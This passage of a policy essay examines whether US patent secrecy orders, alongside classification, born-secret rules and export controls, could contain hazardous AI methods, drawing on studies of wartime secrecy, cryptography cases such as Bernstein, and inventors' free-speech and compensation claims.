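Gross, an economist at Duke University, found 8,475 of the secret applications in the archives of three wartime agencies. By 1979, 6,353 of them had become patents. He excluded the atomic bomb project, whose patents stayed secret after the war. He compared the secret applications with 13,131 patents that officials had considered for secrecy but did not restrict. Most of the orders ended on 30 November 1945, so secrecy could last five years for an invention filed in 1940 but only a few months for one filed in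 1945.

Gross studied later patenting by firms that had patents before 1940 and received at least one secrecy order during the war, comparing them by the share of their wartime filings that the office had made secret. His estimates imply that a firm with all its filings in a field under secrecy was 27 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than a firm with almost none, after allowing for their pre-war records. The gap was still about 25 points in 1956–60. Among firms with fewer than 20 pre-war patents, the gap was 67 points in 1946–50, while firms with wartime government research contracts showed no clear effect.

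Patent records cannot show whether these firms stopped inventing or only stopped filing. Gross leans towards the view that they stopped inventing. Large firms can usually switch to trade secrets more easily than small ones, so he would expect large firms to have reacted more if firms had only stopped filing.

To measure the effect on other inventors, Gross checked whether later patents cited the secret ones. Among firms without government contracts, secret patents filed in 1940 were 6.5 percentage points less likely to receive any citation than similar patents that officials had reviewed but not made secret. For patents filed in 1945, the comparison was 12.9 points more favourable to the secret ones. The missing citations would mainly have come from inventions filed three or four years later, which suggests that secrecy prevented one round of follow-on work but did not suppress the ideas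 permanently. For all firms together, however, Gross found no clear effect on the chance of a citation.

To measure commercial use, he searched the product catalogues of Du Pont, then the largest American chemical manufacturer, for 572 new chemical terms from patent titles. About 10% of the terms from patents that nobody had reviewed for secrecy appeared in the catalogues. Almost none of the terms from secret patents appeared in 1944 or 1946, but by 1949 the difference had disappeared. The evidence covers only one company, and other firms may have sold substitutes in the meantime.

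To test whether the orders kept inventions secret, Gross took 1,143 words that first appeared in patent titles during the war and tracked their use in the full text of other patents and in Google's collection of scanned books. Words from secret patents were about as common as other new words before 1945, then suddenly became more common once the orders ended. Words from patents that officials had reviewed and released did not show this increase in books. Gross concluded that the policy had kept sensitive technology out of public view.

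That conclusion is reasonable, but a lack of public discussion doesn't show that the enemy lacked the knowledge. Gross gives "fission" as an example of a word from the secret patents, but German scientists knew about fission before the war and worked on it throughout. The government was also classifying its own research, so the silence can't be attributed entirely to the secrecy orders.

### Do patents teach anybody anything?

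Some legal scholars think engineers learn little from patents, because lawyers draft them to reveal as little as possible. If so, withholding a patent would protect very little. *Do patents enable disclosure?* (de Rassenfosse, Pellegrino and Raiteri, 2024) tested this with 2,542 patents filed between 1982 and 2000 that had been under secrecy orders.

Nobody can cite an invention while it is secret, so the researchers studied the older, public patents that the secret applications cited. They matched these with other older patents from the same class and year that had received the same number of citations up to the date of the order. The next invention to build on the patents was kept secret in the first group and published in the second. The main comparison covered only orders that lasted more than three years, with 505 patents in the first group and 1,244 in the second.

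While the orders were in force, the first group received 1.35 fewer citations per patent. The researchers call this a 41% reduction, relative to an average of 3.31 across both groups, but it is about 36% relative to the second group's average of 3.72. A statistical model better suited to counts estimated a 29% reduction. The first group did not regain the lost citations in the five years after the orders ended.

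As a check, the researchers looked at orders that lasted less than a year. These should have had no effect, because the office then published patents only when it granted them, usually after about two years. They found no effect. Firms without defence contracts also cited the first group less, so the result does not come only from military contractors filing fewer patents.

The loss was clear among inventors more than 500 kilometres away but not among those nearby, who may have picked up the same knowledge through local contacts. This suggests that distant readers learn from published patents. But a secrecy order also blocks talks, papers and sales, and the study could not separate the effect of these restrictions from that of the missing patent.

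A change in patent law supports the same view. The 18-month publication rule, which took effect in 2000, shortened the secrecy of American patent applications by about two years on average (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2018, *Patent Publication And Technology Spillovers*). Twenty-six Nobel laureates had opposed earlier publication, but patenting and research spending rose, according to CEPR's *Patent publication and innovation*.

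### How much carries over to AI

When a technology is dangerous, secrecy is meant to prevent follow-on work, even though losing that work is also a drawback. Suppose that after an AI method is published, somebody would take 12 months on average to build a dangerous improvement on it, and that secrecy slows such work by 29% to 41%. The average wait would rise to between 17 and 20 months. The extra five to eight months could be valuable if defenders use them, but such a delay would fall far short of containing the knowledge. The estimate is very rough because it uses citations as a proxy for how quickly people invent.

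Secrecy orders may contain AI knowledge less well than they contained the inventions in both studies, because AI researchers learn much more from preprints, code and colleagues than from patents. Many of those inventions were also physical things, such as radar equipment and explosives. A rival who heard about one still had to build it, whereas a programmer can often turn a published algorithm into working software in days.

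Some AI methods are more like radar. If a training method works only with a vast amount of computing power, few groups can use it or discover it by experiment. A secrecy order on such a method might remain effective for longer, provided those few groups are not the ones the government is worried about.

Gross's results for government contractors are somewhat encouraging. Contractors could ask for permission to share a secret invention with trusted people, especially military suppliers, and their secret patents showed no detectable loss of citations. Managed access may therefore have limited the harm from secrecy. But contractors also had government money and a guaranteed customer, so permission to share may not be the reason.

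### Secret algorithms in the 1970s and 1980s

Cryptography is the closest precedent for AI, because a cipher is also an algorithm that a reader can run on an ordinary computer. Until the 1970s, governments did most of the serious work in cryptography. Then university researchers and small companies began making their own discoveries, and some applied for patents.

In April 1978, the patent office imposed secrecy orders on two patent applications at the NSA's request. One was for an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. The other was for the Phasorphone, a cheap voice scrambler for telephones and radios that Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed in Seattle with their own money.

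Both sets of inventors protested publicly. Davida's chancellor took up his case, and the government withdrew his order in June. Nicolai's group went to the press and got its order lifted in October. The publicity drew far more attention to the two devices than their patents would have.

The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, still believed that open research could damage national security, and he asked academics to help find another arrangement. In 1981, a study group of the American Council on Education, which represents universities, recommended a voluntary system. Authors could send the NSA their papers before publication, and the agency could ask for changes. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee would advise them, with two members chosen by the NSA and three by the president's science adviser. Authors could ignore the advice. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented.

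Some researchers sent papers to the NSA, and the agency objected to few of them. Voluntary review could cover work that nobody meant to patent, but it failed to contain one paper in 1989. Ralph Merkle of Xerox had designed new ciphers, and the company decided not to publish his paper after the NSA objected. Copies had already gone to reviewers, and one reached John Gilmore, a programmer and civil-liberties campaigner, who posted it on the internet.

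Other cryptographic secrets lasted much longer. Academics did not publish differential cryptanalysis until about 1990, some 16 years after IBM found it. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented a form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. Researchers at MIT invented essentially the same system four years later and published it. GCHQ did not reveal Cocks's work until 1997.

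IBM and GCHQ kept these secrets inside organisations whose staff had agreed to keep them, at a time when few outsiders were studying the subject. The 1978 orders were meant to silence people who wanted to sell or publish their work in a quickly growing field. Much AI research today is closer to the 1978 cases. Methods that a company has never announced are more like the IBM and GCHQ secrets, but the company can keep them secret without an order.

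### Where an order cannot reach

Whether an order would stop a method from spreading depends on what its inventor plans to do with it.

| What the inventor does | How the method would become public | Could a US secrecy order stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it as a trade secret | Through a leak, a departing employee or study of the product | No, because there is no application |
| Publishes it and never files | Immediately | No |
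| Publishes it, then files within a year | Before the application exists | Too late |
| Files, then posts a preprint | Often within weeks | Only if the order comes first |
| Files and says nothing more | At 18 months | Yes |
| Invents and publishes it abroad | Whenever the team chooses | No |

Secrecy orders can reliably contain hazardous AI knowledge only if inventors file for a patent and then wait to publish. AI companies do file for patents, but the Transformer preprint came out only about three weeks after Google's first patent filing on the design.

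Trade secrecy is a less serious gap than it looks, because a company that hides a method already does most of what a secrecy order would require. The state cannot punish a leak under the Act, though, and may never learn that the method exists. The greater danger comes from people who want to publish and don't care about a patent, such as academics and open-source developers, because the Act does not cover them.

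The third row exists because US law gives inventors a year after their own disclosure to apply for a patent. MIT used that year for RSA, the encryption system named after its inventors, Rivest, Shamir and Adleman. They circulated a memo in April 1977, *Scientific American* described the system in August, and MIT filed in December. An order the following spring would have covered a method that the magazine's readers already knew. By publishing first, MIT lost patent rights in most other countries, where the rules are stricter. Companies that want patents abroad therefore have a reason to file before they publish, which gives screeners a chance to review the application while the finding is still secret.

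Screening also takes time. If other people would need 12 months on average to find the same method, there is a 39% chance that somebody finds it during a six-month review. That person might not publish it, but the inventor would no longer be the only one able to do so.

A 1987 case involved two of these gaps. Adi Shamir and his colleagues at the Weizmann Institute in Israel had invented a way for people to prove their identity with a zero-knowledge proof, the technique Google later used to hide its quantum circuits. They had applied for a US patent and already presented the work at conferences when the patent office, at the US Army's request, ordered them to keep it secret. The government soon withdrew the order because the inventors were not Americans and had done the work in Israel.

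The earlier example of ten laboratories shows the limits of secrecy orders. All ten hold the same dangerous finding, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly publishing it. An order that silences one of them lowers the chance that at least one publishes from 65% to 61%. Silencing five would lower it to 41%, and American orders can do no better if the other five are abroad or never file patents.

### Whether the threat of an order discourages filing

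An inventor who fears a secrecy order can choose not to apply for a patent. At a meeting on peacetime secrecy in August 1945, several officials predicted that it would drive invention underground. In 2012, when the patent office asked about orders to protect economic security, industry and lawyers' associations warned that companies would avoid the patent system or do less research.

These groups had a stake in the answer, but Gross's findings give their warning some support. The firms that withdrew most after the war were small and had no government customer, as is true of many AI start-ups. But the firms he studied had lived through far more orders than anyone proposes today. So few orders are issued now that most AI inventors have probably never heard of them, so the threat can hardly be deterring them. That would change if the government began issuing hundreds of orders on AI methods.

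Patent applications give officials an early, detailed look at private research. Heavy use of secrecy orders could lead companies to stop filing, and officials would then lose that information about the most worrying work.

### Possible repairs and their costs

Congress has closed a similar gap before. Inventors could avoid the 1940 secrecy law by filing abroad first, so a year later Congress banned foreign filing without permission. But the ban could put inventors' foreign patent rights at risk. Gross recounts that the National Cash Register company stood to lose its British patent rights unless it pursued an application in Britain, which an American order forbade.

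Faster screening would be the cheapest fix. If specialists checked AI applications within 30 days, the chance of rediscovery during the review would fall from 39% to 8%, on the same 12-month assumption. That would still have been too slow for the Transformer. The office would also have to compete with AI companies to hire more people who understand both machine learning and its misuse.

Congress could also forbid applicants in listed fields to publish until the screeners have finished. This would prevent a preprint from appearing before a secrecy order could be issued, but it would silence many people with harmless inventions to catch a few dangerous ones. It would also face the same free-speech objections as the orders and give researchers another reason not to file.

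Abolishing the grace year for hazardous methods would make inventors choose between early publication and a patent. Some companies would wait to publish. Academics who care more about the paper would publish anyway and lose the patent, so the method would still become public. Before each talk, universities would also have to work out whether a method counted as hazardous, usually without seeing the classified list.

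Allied governments could agree to impose matching orders, as some already do for military inventions. Each additional government would bind more laboratories, but more officials would have to learn the secret. Such an agreement would probably leave out China, so it would do little to contain a method that Chinese researchers were close to finding.

A broader change would let the government order secrecy for methods that nobody has tried to patent, including those in trade secrets and preprints. Officials would have to require laboratories to report their research in order to find these methods, so the secrecy orders would no longer depend much on the patent system.

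Voluntary review before publication would cover the same material, but it could not stop anyone who declined to take part. *Dangerous Minds*, a law journal article on biological research, describes a similar proposal by the US National Academy of Sciences for reviewing risky experiments and their results. Such review can reach university teams that will never file a patent, and it can draw on outside scientists.

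Any of these schemes would need a better way of ending secrecy. During the war, one agency's recommendation was enough to impose an order, but all four reviewing agencies had to agree before the office could lift it, which took two to six months. An official wrote in 1945 that reviewers naturally tended to be cautious and leave orders in place. Congress could instead make orders on AI methods lapse after six months unless the agency shows that the method is still dangerous and secret. Agencies would sometimes miss the deadline and release something harmful. But if the mean time to rediscovery is 12 months, there is a 63% chance that somebody else will find the method within a year. Once that rediscovery becomes public, the order restrains only the inventor who obeyed it.

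## Free speech, fair hearing and compensation under secrecy orders

An inventor who obeys a secrecy order cannot talk freely about their own work. The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech, and American courts rarely allow prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it takes place. Judges distrust prior restraint more than punishment afterwards. People under such a ban may also keep quiet about things they could lawfully say, and the public cannot judge speech it has not heard.

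In the leading case, from 1971, the government tried to stop the New York Times and the Washington Post from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. The Supreme Court held that every prior restraint carries "a heavy presumption" against its validity, which the government had not overcome. Justice Potter Stewart, in the majority, was not convinced that disclosure would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

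A secrecy order requires only the agency's opinion that publication would be harmful. The House Committee on Government Operations called this test "subjective and absolute" in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The committee also found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate or considered whether the Invention Secrecy Act complied with the First Amendment.

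Nestor asks how the government can silence a private inventor, whose information never came from the government, if it could not stop newspapers from printing its own classified documents.

### The government's best answers

Nobody has to apply for a patent. The director of the NSA made this point about George Davida, whose cipher device came under a secrecy order in 1978. If Davida had published in academic journals instead, the director said, "there would have been no question of a secrecy order." On this view, a patent is a benefit that the state grants and can attach conditions to.

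That argument justifies withholding the patent, but it is a much weaker reason for banning speech. If silence were only a condition of getting a patent, inventors could withdraw their applications and talk. But the patent office told the House committee that an order continues even after the inventor abandons the application.

The government could also argue that technical detail differs from political speech. The Pentagon Papers concerned a war that voters were arguing about, whereas instructions for an automated cyberattack contribute little to public debate. Nestor accepts that the 1971 Pentagon Papers case was special in this way. Courts have also been somewhat more willing to allow prior restraints in copyright and trade-secret cases. She replies that people in those cases wanted to disclose someone else's material, while an inventor wants to disclose their own.

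The government's best answer is that some disclosures would do grave and direct harm. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said that nobody would question the government's power to stop publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In the 1979 *Progressive* case, a federal judge relied on that exception to block a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb.

Nestor concludes that the Act as a whole may be constitutional, but that an inventor could still have a strong case against a particular order. For AI, the details of the method would then be decisive. A working attack on hospital networks resembles the sailing dates of troopships, but a cheaper way to train every kind of model does not, because any harm would depend on what many other people later did with it.

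### Bernstein and the export of source code

In the 1990s, an appeals court heard the dispute over whether the government can restrict an algorithm as a tool without restricting speech. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He wanted to publish its source code, a paper about it, and instructions in English for programming it. The State Department classed Snuffle as a munition and told him he needed an export licence for all three. After he sued, the department conceded that the paper did not need one.

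The Commerce Department later took over the rules, which let anyone publish encryption code in a printed book but required a licence to put the same code on a floppy disk or on a website that foreigners could reach.

In the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), two of three judges ruled for Bernstein. The government argued that source code controls a computer, so restricting it was like restricting a device. The majority answered that people write source code for other people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas precisely, much as economists use graphs. They also rejected the idea that "one drop of 'direct functionality'" removes First Amendment protection. They pointed out that computers would soon obey spoken commands, and said this should not give the government the power to censor speech.

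Judge Nelson dissented. He accepted that Bernstein himself used code to communicate, but thought that most people who obtain encryption code want to encrypt messages and have no interest in the ideas behind it. He would have let Bernstein challenge the rules as they applied to him, without striking them down for everyone.

The majority then applied safeguards from *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. No court has applied them to secrecy orders, but the comparison is easy to make.

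| What *Freedman* requires | Export rules in Bernstein's case | Secrecy orders |
|---|---|---|
| A brief, fixed time limit | 90 days, but no limit once officials referred the case to the president | One year, renewable without limit |
| Prompt review by a court | None | An appeal to the secretary of commerce; no prompt court review |
| The censor must go to court and prove its case | The author had to apply for a licence | The inventor has to petition for release |

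Secrecy orders do about as badly as the export rules. Officials judge each invention separately and must renew their finding every year, which the government might cite in defense of the orders, but the same agency makes the finding each time without having to persuade a judge.

On 30 September 1999, in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999), the Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion in Bernstein's favor and ordered a rehearing before a larger panel. Before the case could be reheard, the government changed its rules in January 2000 to allow the Commerce Department to exempt publicly available encryption code from licensing, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. Bernstein continued his challenge, but a judge dismissed it in 2003 because the government was not threatening to enforce the rules against him.

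The withdrawn opinion is therefore useful for its reasoning but is not binding. A different appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects source code. It added that judges should consider the code's practical function when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

### Papers, code and weights

An AI paper has the strongest claim to protection, because it explains ideas to readers and does nothing by itself. In the Bernstein case, even the State Department stopped trying to restrict Bernstein's paper. Research code has the next strongest claim, especially if other researchers would read it to understand the method. A finished hacking tool is closer to what Judge Nelson had in mind, since nearly everyone who downloads it would want to run it.

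Model weights have a weaker claim to free-speech protection than source code. The majority protected source code because people write and read it, and stressed that they did "not hold that all software is expressive". Nobody writes weights by hand, and a person can learn almost nothing directly from reading billions of numbers. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* takes a similar view of weights. But researchers study weights to learn how models work, so a lawyer could argue that publishing them communicates something. No court appears to have decided the question.

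Prompts are harder to classify because a prompt that removes a chatbot's safeguards is both a sentence and a tool. AI agents now follow instructions in ordinary English, which is close to the future that the Bernstein majority predicted.

A secrecy order on an AI invention would restrict the material with the strongest claim to free speech protection, because a patent application describes a method in words, diagrams and sometimes code, and normally contains no model weights. A separate law against distributing dangerous weights might survive a First Amendment challenge more easily.

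### Why courts have hardly tested the question

An inventor who thinks a secrecy order is unconstitutional might sue before it is issued, while it is in force, or after it ends, but each option has its own problem.

A federal court will hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means an actual or imminent injury that the defendant caused and a ruling could remedy. An inventor who sued before receiving a secrecy order would have to show that one was imminent, which is hard to show because the agencies' decisions and current list of sensitive subjects are secret. Nestor notes that suing may also make an order less likely, because more people would learn of the invention. Filing the papers under seal, so that only the court and the parties can read them, would reduce that effect.

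While the order is in force, the inventor clearly suffers an injury. But they risk the penalties for disclosure if they describe the invention to anyone without permission, even to argue about the order. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep sensitive evidence out of a case. If the subject of the case is a state secret, the court may have to dismiss the case.

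The privilege does not always defeat an inventor's claim. In *Halpern v. United States* (1958), an appeals court allowed an inventor under a secrecy order to have a closed hearing, as long as the hearing carried no serious risk of revealing military secrets. Such a hearing would be harder to arrange if the inventor needed to see new classified evidence, such as an agency's reasons for thinking an AI method dangerous.

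After a secrecy order ends, everyone can discuss the invention openly, but the injury is in the past. The Supreme Court made it difficult to get an injunction over a past injury in *City of Los Angeles v. Lyons* (1983). Police had put Adolph Lyons in a chokehold during a traffic stop, and he asked for an injunction against the practice. The court refused because he could not show that police were likely to choke him again. An inventor whose order has ended would also struggle to show that another order was likely.

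Nestor searched two legal databases and found only two secrecy-order cases that raised a First Amendment claim. One was *Damnjanovic v. Air Force*. In the other, the plaintiff never identified a secrecy order. Her search could not have found cases still under seal.

### Damnjanovic v. Air Force

Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, two Michigan inventors, designed a way to protect military and civilian aircraft from heat-seeking missiles. The dates up to the lawsuit come from *Complaint and Jury Demand* (Damnjanovic and Damnjanovic, 2014).

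| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 July 2007 | They apply for a patent |
| 22 January 2009 | The commissioner issues a secrecy order at the Air Force's request |
| 21 November 2011 | The patent office finds the invention patentable but withholds the patent |
| June and July 2012 | They claim compensation from the Air Force |
| 21 November 2013 | The commissioner issues a second order |
| 20 March 2014 | The government rejects their whole claim |
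| 14 May 2014 | They sue |
| 22 September 2015 | The court dismisses their First Amendment claim |
| December 2015 | The government settles for $63,000 |

They asked mainly for compensation. Failing that, they asked the court to declare the Act unconstitutional, because it stopped them from describing their invention even to potential customers.

In *Damnjanovic v. U.S. Dept. of Air Force* (2015), a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan granted only part of the government's motion to dismiss a couple's lawsuit over secrecy orders. The government had lifted the orders by the time she ruled, and the free-speech claim failed because the harms were "past injuries", in a passage the Federation of American Scientists (2016) quotes. The Air Force had argued that no live dispute about speech remained because the couple wanted only a declaration about their speech,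 not money for having lost it.

The judge did not decide whether the orders had been lawful. The couple had obeyed them until they received permission to speak, and by then it was too late to challenge the orders.

The court's *Order Entering Judgment* (2015) awarded them a lump sum of $63,000. That is a little under $1,000 for each month of secrecy, counting only from the first order to the day they sued. Financial Advisor's *Congratulations, Your Genius Patent Is Now a Military Secret* called it a rare payment to private inventors and noted that it ended a lawsuit that could have threatened the Act.

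The House committee learned that since 1958 only three appeals had reached the Commerce Department, and that each time the government had rescinded the order before the secretary could decide. The government had also withdrawn Davida's order soon after he protested. This helps the inventors who complain, but it also means that the government tends to withdraw the orders a court would be most likely to strike down before any court can rule on them.

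### Farag, who asked for an order

Farag, an inventor, applied for a patent on what he described as a cheap, fast way to separate uranium-235, the isotope used in reactors and bombs. He asked for a secrecy order, but the Defense and Energy Departments refused. Acting as his own lawyer, he sued to stop publication. He later added a demand for $500 million, the damages he believed he would have been owed if an order had kept him from filing abroad.

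In August 2007 a federal court in Illinois found that Farag had no standing because the danger that a terrorist would read his application was "too remote and generalized". Nestor thinks this remark calls every secrecy order into question, since all of them rest on what might happen if the wrong person reads a patent. That conclusion is too broad, because the court was deciding whether Farag himself faced a definite injury, and an agency does not have to show that anyone in particular would be hurt.

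His case shows that an inventor's fears are a poor guide to what the agencies will do. If an AI researcher applies to patent a method hoping the government will keep it secret, the patent office may publish it instead.

A more promising precedent is a lawsuit by former officials who must submit their writing to intelligence agencies before publishing. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Edgar v. Coats*, a judge found in 2020 that they had standing to sue because the rules had already deterred them from speaking, although he dismissed their case. An inventor could try the same argument before any order exists. But unlike the officials, who were already subject to review, an inventor without an order is free to publish.

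### Getting a fair hearing from the agencies

Most inventors will never reach a court, so the government's internal procedure matters more to them. The House committee thought this procedure raised serious questions of due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the government takes away liberty or property.

One concerned the rule that an inventor must petition the agency behind the order before appealing to the secretary of commerce. Congress deleted that step from the bill in 1951, but the patent office later restored it by regulation. The office defended it as a quick way to get a decision from the people who knew most about the technology. They probably do know the most, but they have already decided in favor of secrecy.

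The committee also accused the government of contradicting itself about what an order covers. The patent office said that something secret remained after an inventor abandoned an application, but when an inventor asked for compensation, the defence agencies said there was nothing of recognisable value until the office had found the invention patentable.

### Two routes to compensation

Before 1951, inventors could claim compensation only if the government used their invention. The Act also lets them claim for damage that the order itself causes. They can do so in two ways.

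The first option is to claim compensation from the agency that asked for the order. The inventor can do this from when the patent office says it would grant the patent if not for the order until six years after the patent issues. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, *35 USC 183* lets the agency pay up to 75% of what it considers fair. The inventor can then sue for the rest in either the Court of Federal Claims or their home district court.

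Alton Hornback filed a compensation claim with the Air Force over a sensor he had invented. According to the Federal Circuit (1994), the Air Force denied the claim in 1988, and he sued while the secrecy order was still in force.

The second way is to skip the agency and sue once the patent has issued. The inventor avoids negotiating with an agency that has little reason to settle, but the patent can't issue until the order ends, which may take decades.

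Even the first way can be slow. The Damnjanovics had been under an order for 34 months before they could file a claim, and the government took about another 20 months to reject it. The invented Pittsburgh start-up in the earlier example would have to wait from May 2027 until March 2029 to ask for compensation.

The inventor then has to prove a loss. According to an *Opinion and Order* in a later compensation case, the owner must show "actual damage", not speculation about what might have sold. The Damnjanovics complained that this was nearly impossible, because the order had stopped them from finding the customers whose purchases would have proved their loss. Defence agencies have also argued that an order costs the inventor nothing if the government was the only possible buyer and chose not to buy.

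The best evidence would be a deal that fell through because of the order. David Pelton Moore, who testified to the House committee at about 102, had invented a rubber-based explosive and interested the United Mine Workers in financing it. The union dropped out after he received a secrecy order in 1956. The order lasted about a year, and nobody ever told Moore which agency had requested it. He sued over the government's alleged use of the invention but did not file a claim under the Act.

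The inventor must also show that the order caused the loss. Honeywell tried to show this after the government lifted a long-running secrecy order on night-vision goggles in 2000. Courthouse News reports that the patent office rejected a related application from 2002 and that Honeywell blamed the rejection on the delay. The claim failed because the 2002 application was not based on the original one.

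Claims for use are also limited. When Hornback returned to court years later, the Federal Circuit held in *Hornback v. United States* (2010) that the Act did not cover the government's use of his invention after the patent issued. An owner needs an ordinary patent claim for that later use.

The 1980 House report called the right to compensation "more illusory than real" after reviewing earlier claims. Inventors had filed 29 with the Defense Department since 1945, fewer than one per thousand orders the armed services had requested. Eight had been settled, three of them without a lawsuit, and the department had denied ten. One was the subject of a special bill in Congress, and the other ten were still in court or undecided.

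Claimants have some chance of compensation, with eight settlements against ten denials, but large companies won the biggest settlements. International Telephone and Telegraph received $1 million in 1961 for past use of a radar invention, plus a licence worth up to $2.9 million over 12 years. General Electric received $1,275,000 in 1977 for another. In both cases the government had used the invention, and the companies also had patent infringement claims. A start-up whose AI method the government keeps secret but never uses would be in a much worse position.

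Compensation also does little for someone who wanted to publish and had no plans to sell anything. An academic under a secrecy order loses priority, credit and perhaps a job offer, and would struggle to estimate the monetary value of any of them.

### Nestor's reforms

Nestor (2026) proposes that inventors keep their standing to challenge a secrecy order after it ends, so that a court can still decide whether the order was lawful. She compares this to pausing the deadline for a lawsuit while the plaintiff is unable to sue. The reform would expose no secrets, because the government would already have released the invention.

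It may be harder to enact than it sounds. The Constitution requires a live injury, so Congress cannot waive that requirement. A safer way would be to let inventors claim a modest fixed sum for unlawful silencing. Seeking money for a past wrong would answer the Air Force's argument in Damnjanovic.

She also wants closed hearings and sealed papers so that courts can better review an order while the invention is still secret. This is the only one of her reforms that could free an inventor from an order early, but the review would have to be fast. The Damnjanovics waited 16 months for a ruling. If other people take 12 months on average to find the same AI method, there is a 74% chance that somebody finds it within 16 months. A judge with a security clearance and a deadline of a few weeks would be more useful than a full trial.

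Her third proposal is that the government give inventors fuller notice by publishing a version of its list of sensitive subjects, so that they could tell in advance whether an order was likely. Britain released its list in 2008 with little blacked out, including entries as plain as "amphibious equipment". Britain and the United States honour some of each other's orders, so Nestor doubts that the American list needs so much more secrecy.

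The main objection is that a detailed list would help adversaries. Someone can combine many harmless facts into a dangerous one, an idea lawyers call the mosaic theory. Nestor accepts this worry as legitimate, but cites scholars who say officials have used the theory to hide controversial or embarrassing activities.

For AI, the answer depends on how specific the list is. An adversary would learn nothing from an entry for "machine learning", and it would alarm thousands of inventors with harmless applications. An entry for one particular way of finding software flaws would give useful notice to the few people working on it, but a hostile government would also learn which line of research American officials fear. An intermediate entry, such as "automated discovery of software vulnerabilities", would reveal little that an informed reader could not guess.

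## Choosing among other government powers over AI knowledge

A patent secrecy order affects only people who apply for a patent, but the United States has other powers over knowledge. It can classify research it funds. It treats some nuclear information as secret no matter who discovers it, and it can require a company to get a licence before sharing technology with foreigners. Since June 2026, it has asked AI developers to let it test their most capable models before release. Researchers at MIRI, the non-profit that stopped publishing most of its results in 2018, have drafted an international agreement that would ban some AI research.

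| Power | What it covers | When it applies | Whom it binds | Who can review it | Does it reach AI insights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patent secrecy order | An invention in a patent application | After filing | The inventor and others who know of the order | The agency, then the secretary of commerce | Yes, if somebody files |
| Classification | Information the government owns, controls or pays for | Usually from the start of a project | Mainly people with clearances | The agency, then a panel of officials | Yes, in government work |
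| Born secret | Nuclear weapons, and the making and use of their fuel | From the moment the information exists | Everyone | The Department of Energy, and a court if the government sues | No, since no AI version exists |
| Export controls | Goods, software and unpublished technology | Before a transfer abroad or to a foreigner | Anyone making the transfer | The Commerce Department, with little court review | Yes, until somebody publishes them |
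| Executive Order 14409 | AI models with advanced cyber abilities | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Developers who volunteer | No outside reviewer named | Only indirectly |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Research that leads towards superintelligence | Before the research starts | Member countries and everyone in them | An international body | Yes |

### Classifying work the government pays for

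Under Executive Order 13526 of 2009, American officials can classify information only if the government owns, controls or commissioned it, and only if they can describe the damage that disclosure would do. They may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear connection with national security.

An agency that wants to keep an AI project secret normally requires secrecy in the contract. The researchers get security clearances and sign agreements that still bind them after they leave. A researcher who thinks the secrecy is unjustified can challenge it inside the agency, and then before a panel of officials from several agencies.

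Classification can begin before the first experiment, before any preprint exists, but it works badly when the danger is unexpected. Under a 1985 directive from President Reagan, agencies are to leave the results of fundamental research unrestricted, as far as possible, unless they classify them. The H5N1 bird flu teams had US funding but no classified contracts, and the government ended up asking journals to cut parts of their papers.

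A method that a company develops with its own money is normally outside the classification system. But if the government tests the company's models, it can classify what it learns. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, warns that developers without security clearances may not find out how their own models scored.

### Information that is born secret

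Under nuclear law, certain information is secret from the moment it exists until officials release it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, calls this information "Restricted Data" and defines it as all information about three subjects: the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special material that fuels them, and the use of that material to produce energy. A physicist who worked out a bomb design alone, with no government money, would still be holding Restricted Data.

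The Act forbids patents on inventions useful only in atomic weapons. It also covers inventors who avoid the patent office, because anyone who invents a way of producing bomb material must report it to the government within 180 days unless they describe it in a patent application.

The rule had its one big court test in 1979. Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with no clearance, had pieced together roughly how a hydrogen bomb works from public sources, interviews and tours of weapons factories. *The Progressive*, a monthly magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print his article. The Department of Energy read a draft, claimed it contained Restricted Data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

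On 26 March, Judge Robert Warren barred publication of the article. He thought it might help a medium-sized country get a hydrogen bomb sooner, though he accepted that it was not a construction manual.

The lawsuit attracted other people to the subject. A researcher helping the magazine found weapons reports that officials had declassified by mistake and put on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Charles Hansen, a programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons, explained what he knew in a letter to a senator, and a newspaper in Madison printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and Morland's article appeared in November. An appeals court had heard the case but never ruled, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional when the government applies it to a private citizen's own work.

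The injunction lasted less than six months, and the dispute drew attention to the secret, much as Google's announcement did to its quantum circuits. No country is known to have built a hydrogen bomb with Morland's help, but that may be more because the bomb is hard to build than because the secret was well kept.

### What an AI version would have to define

Congress could name the nuclear subjects in one sentence because they are narrow and have few other uses. Writing an AI law this way would be hard. If the law covered methods that make a model better at finding software flaws, it would also keep secret the tools that defenders use to repair them. A law covering methods that greatly reduce the cost of training would have applied to the Transformer architecture.

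The law would also need a test that researchers could apply on their own the day they made a discovery, because the duty of silence would begin before any official had seen the work. The law would have to exempt methods that are already public, or millions of people would be breaking it. Someone would also have to release findings that turned out to be harmless. Nuclear information stays secret until officials act, and the same default in AI would leave officials with an enormous number of papers to review.

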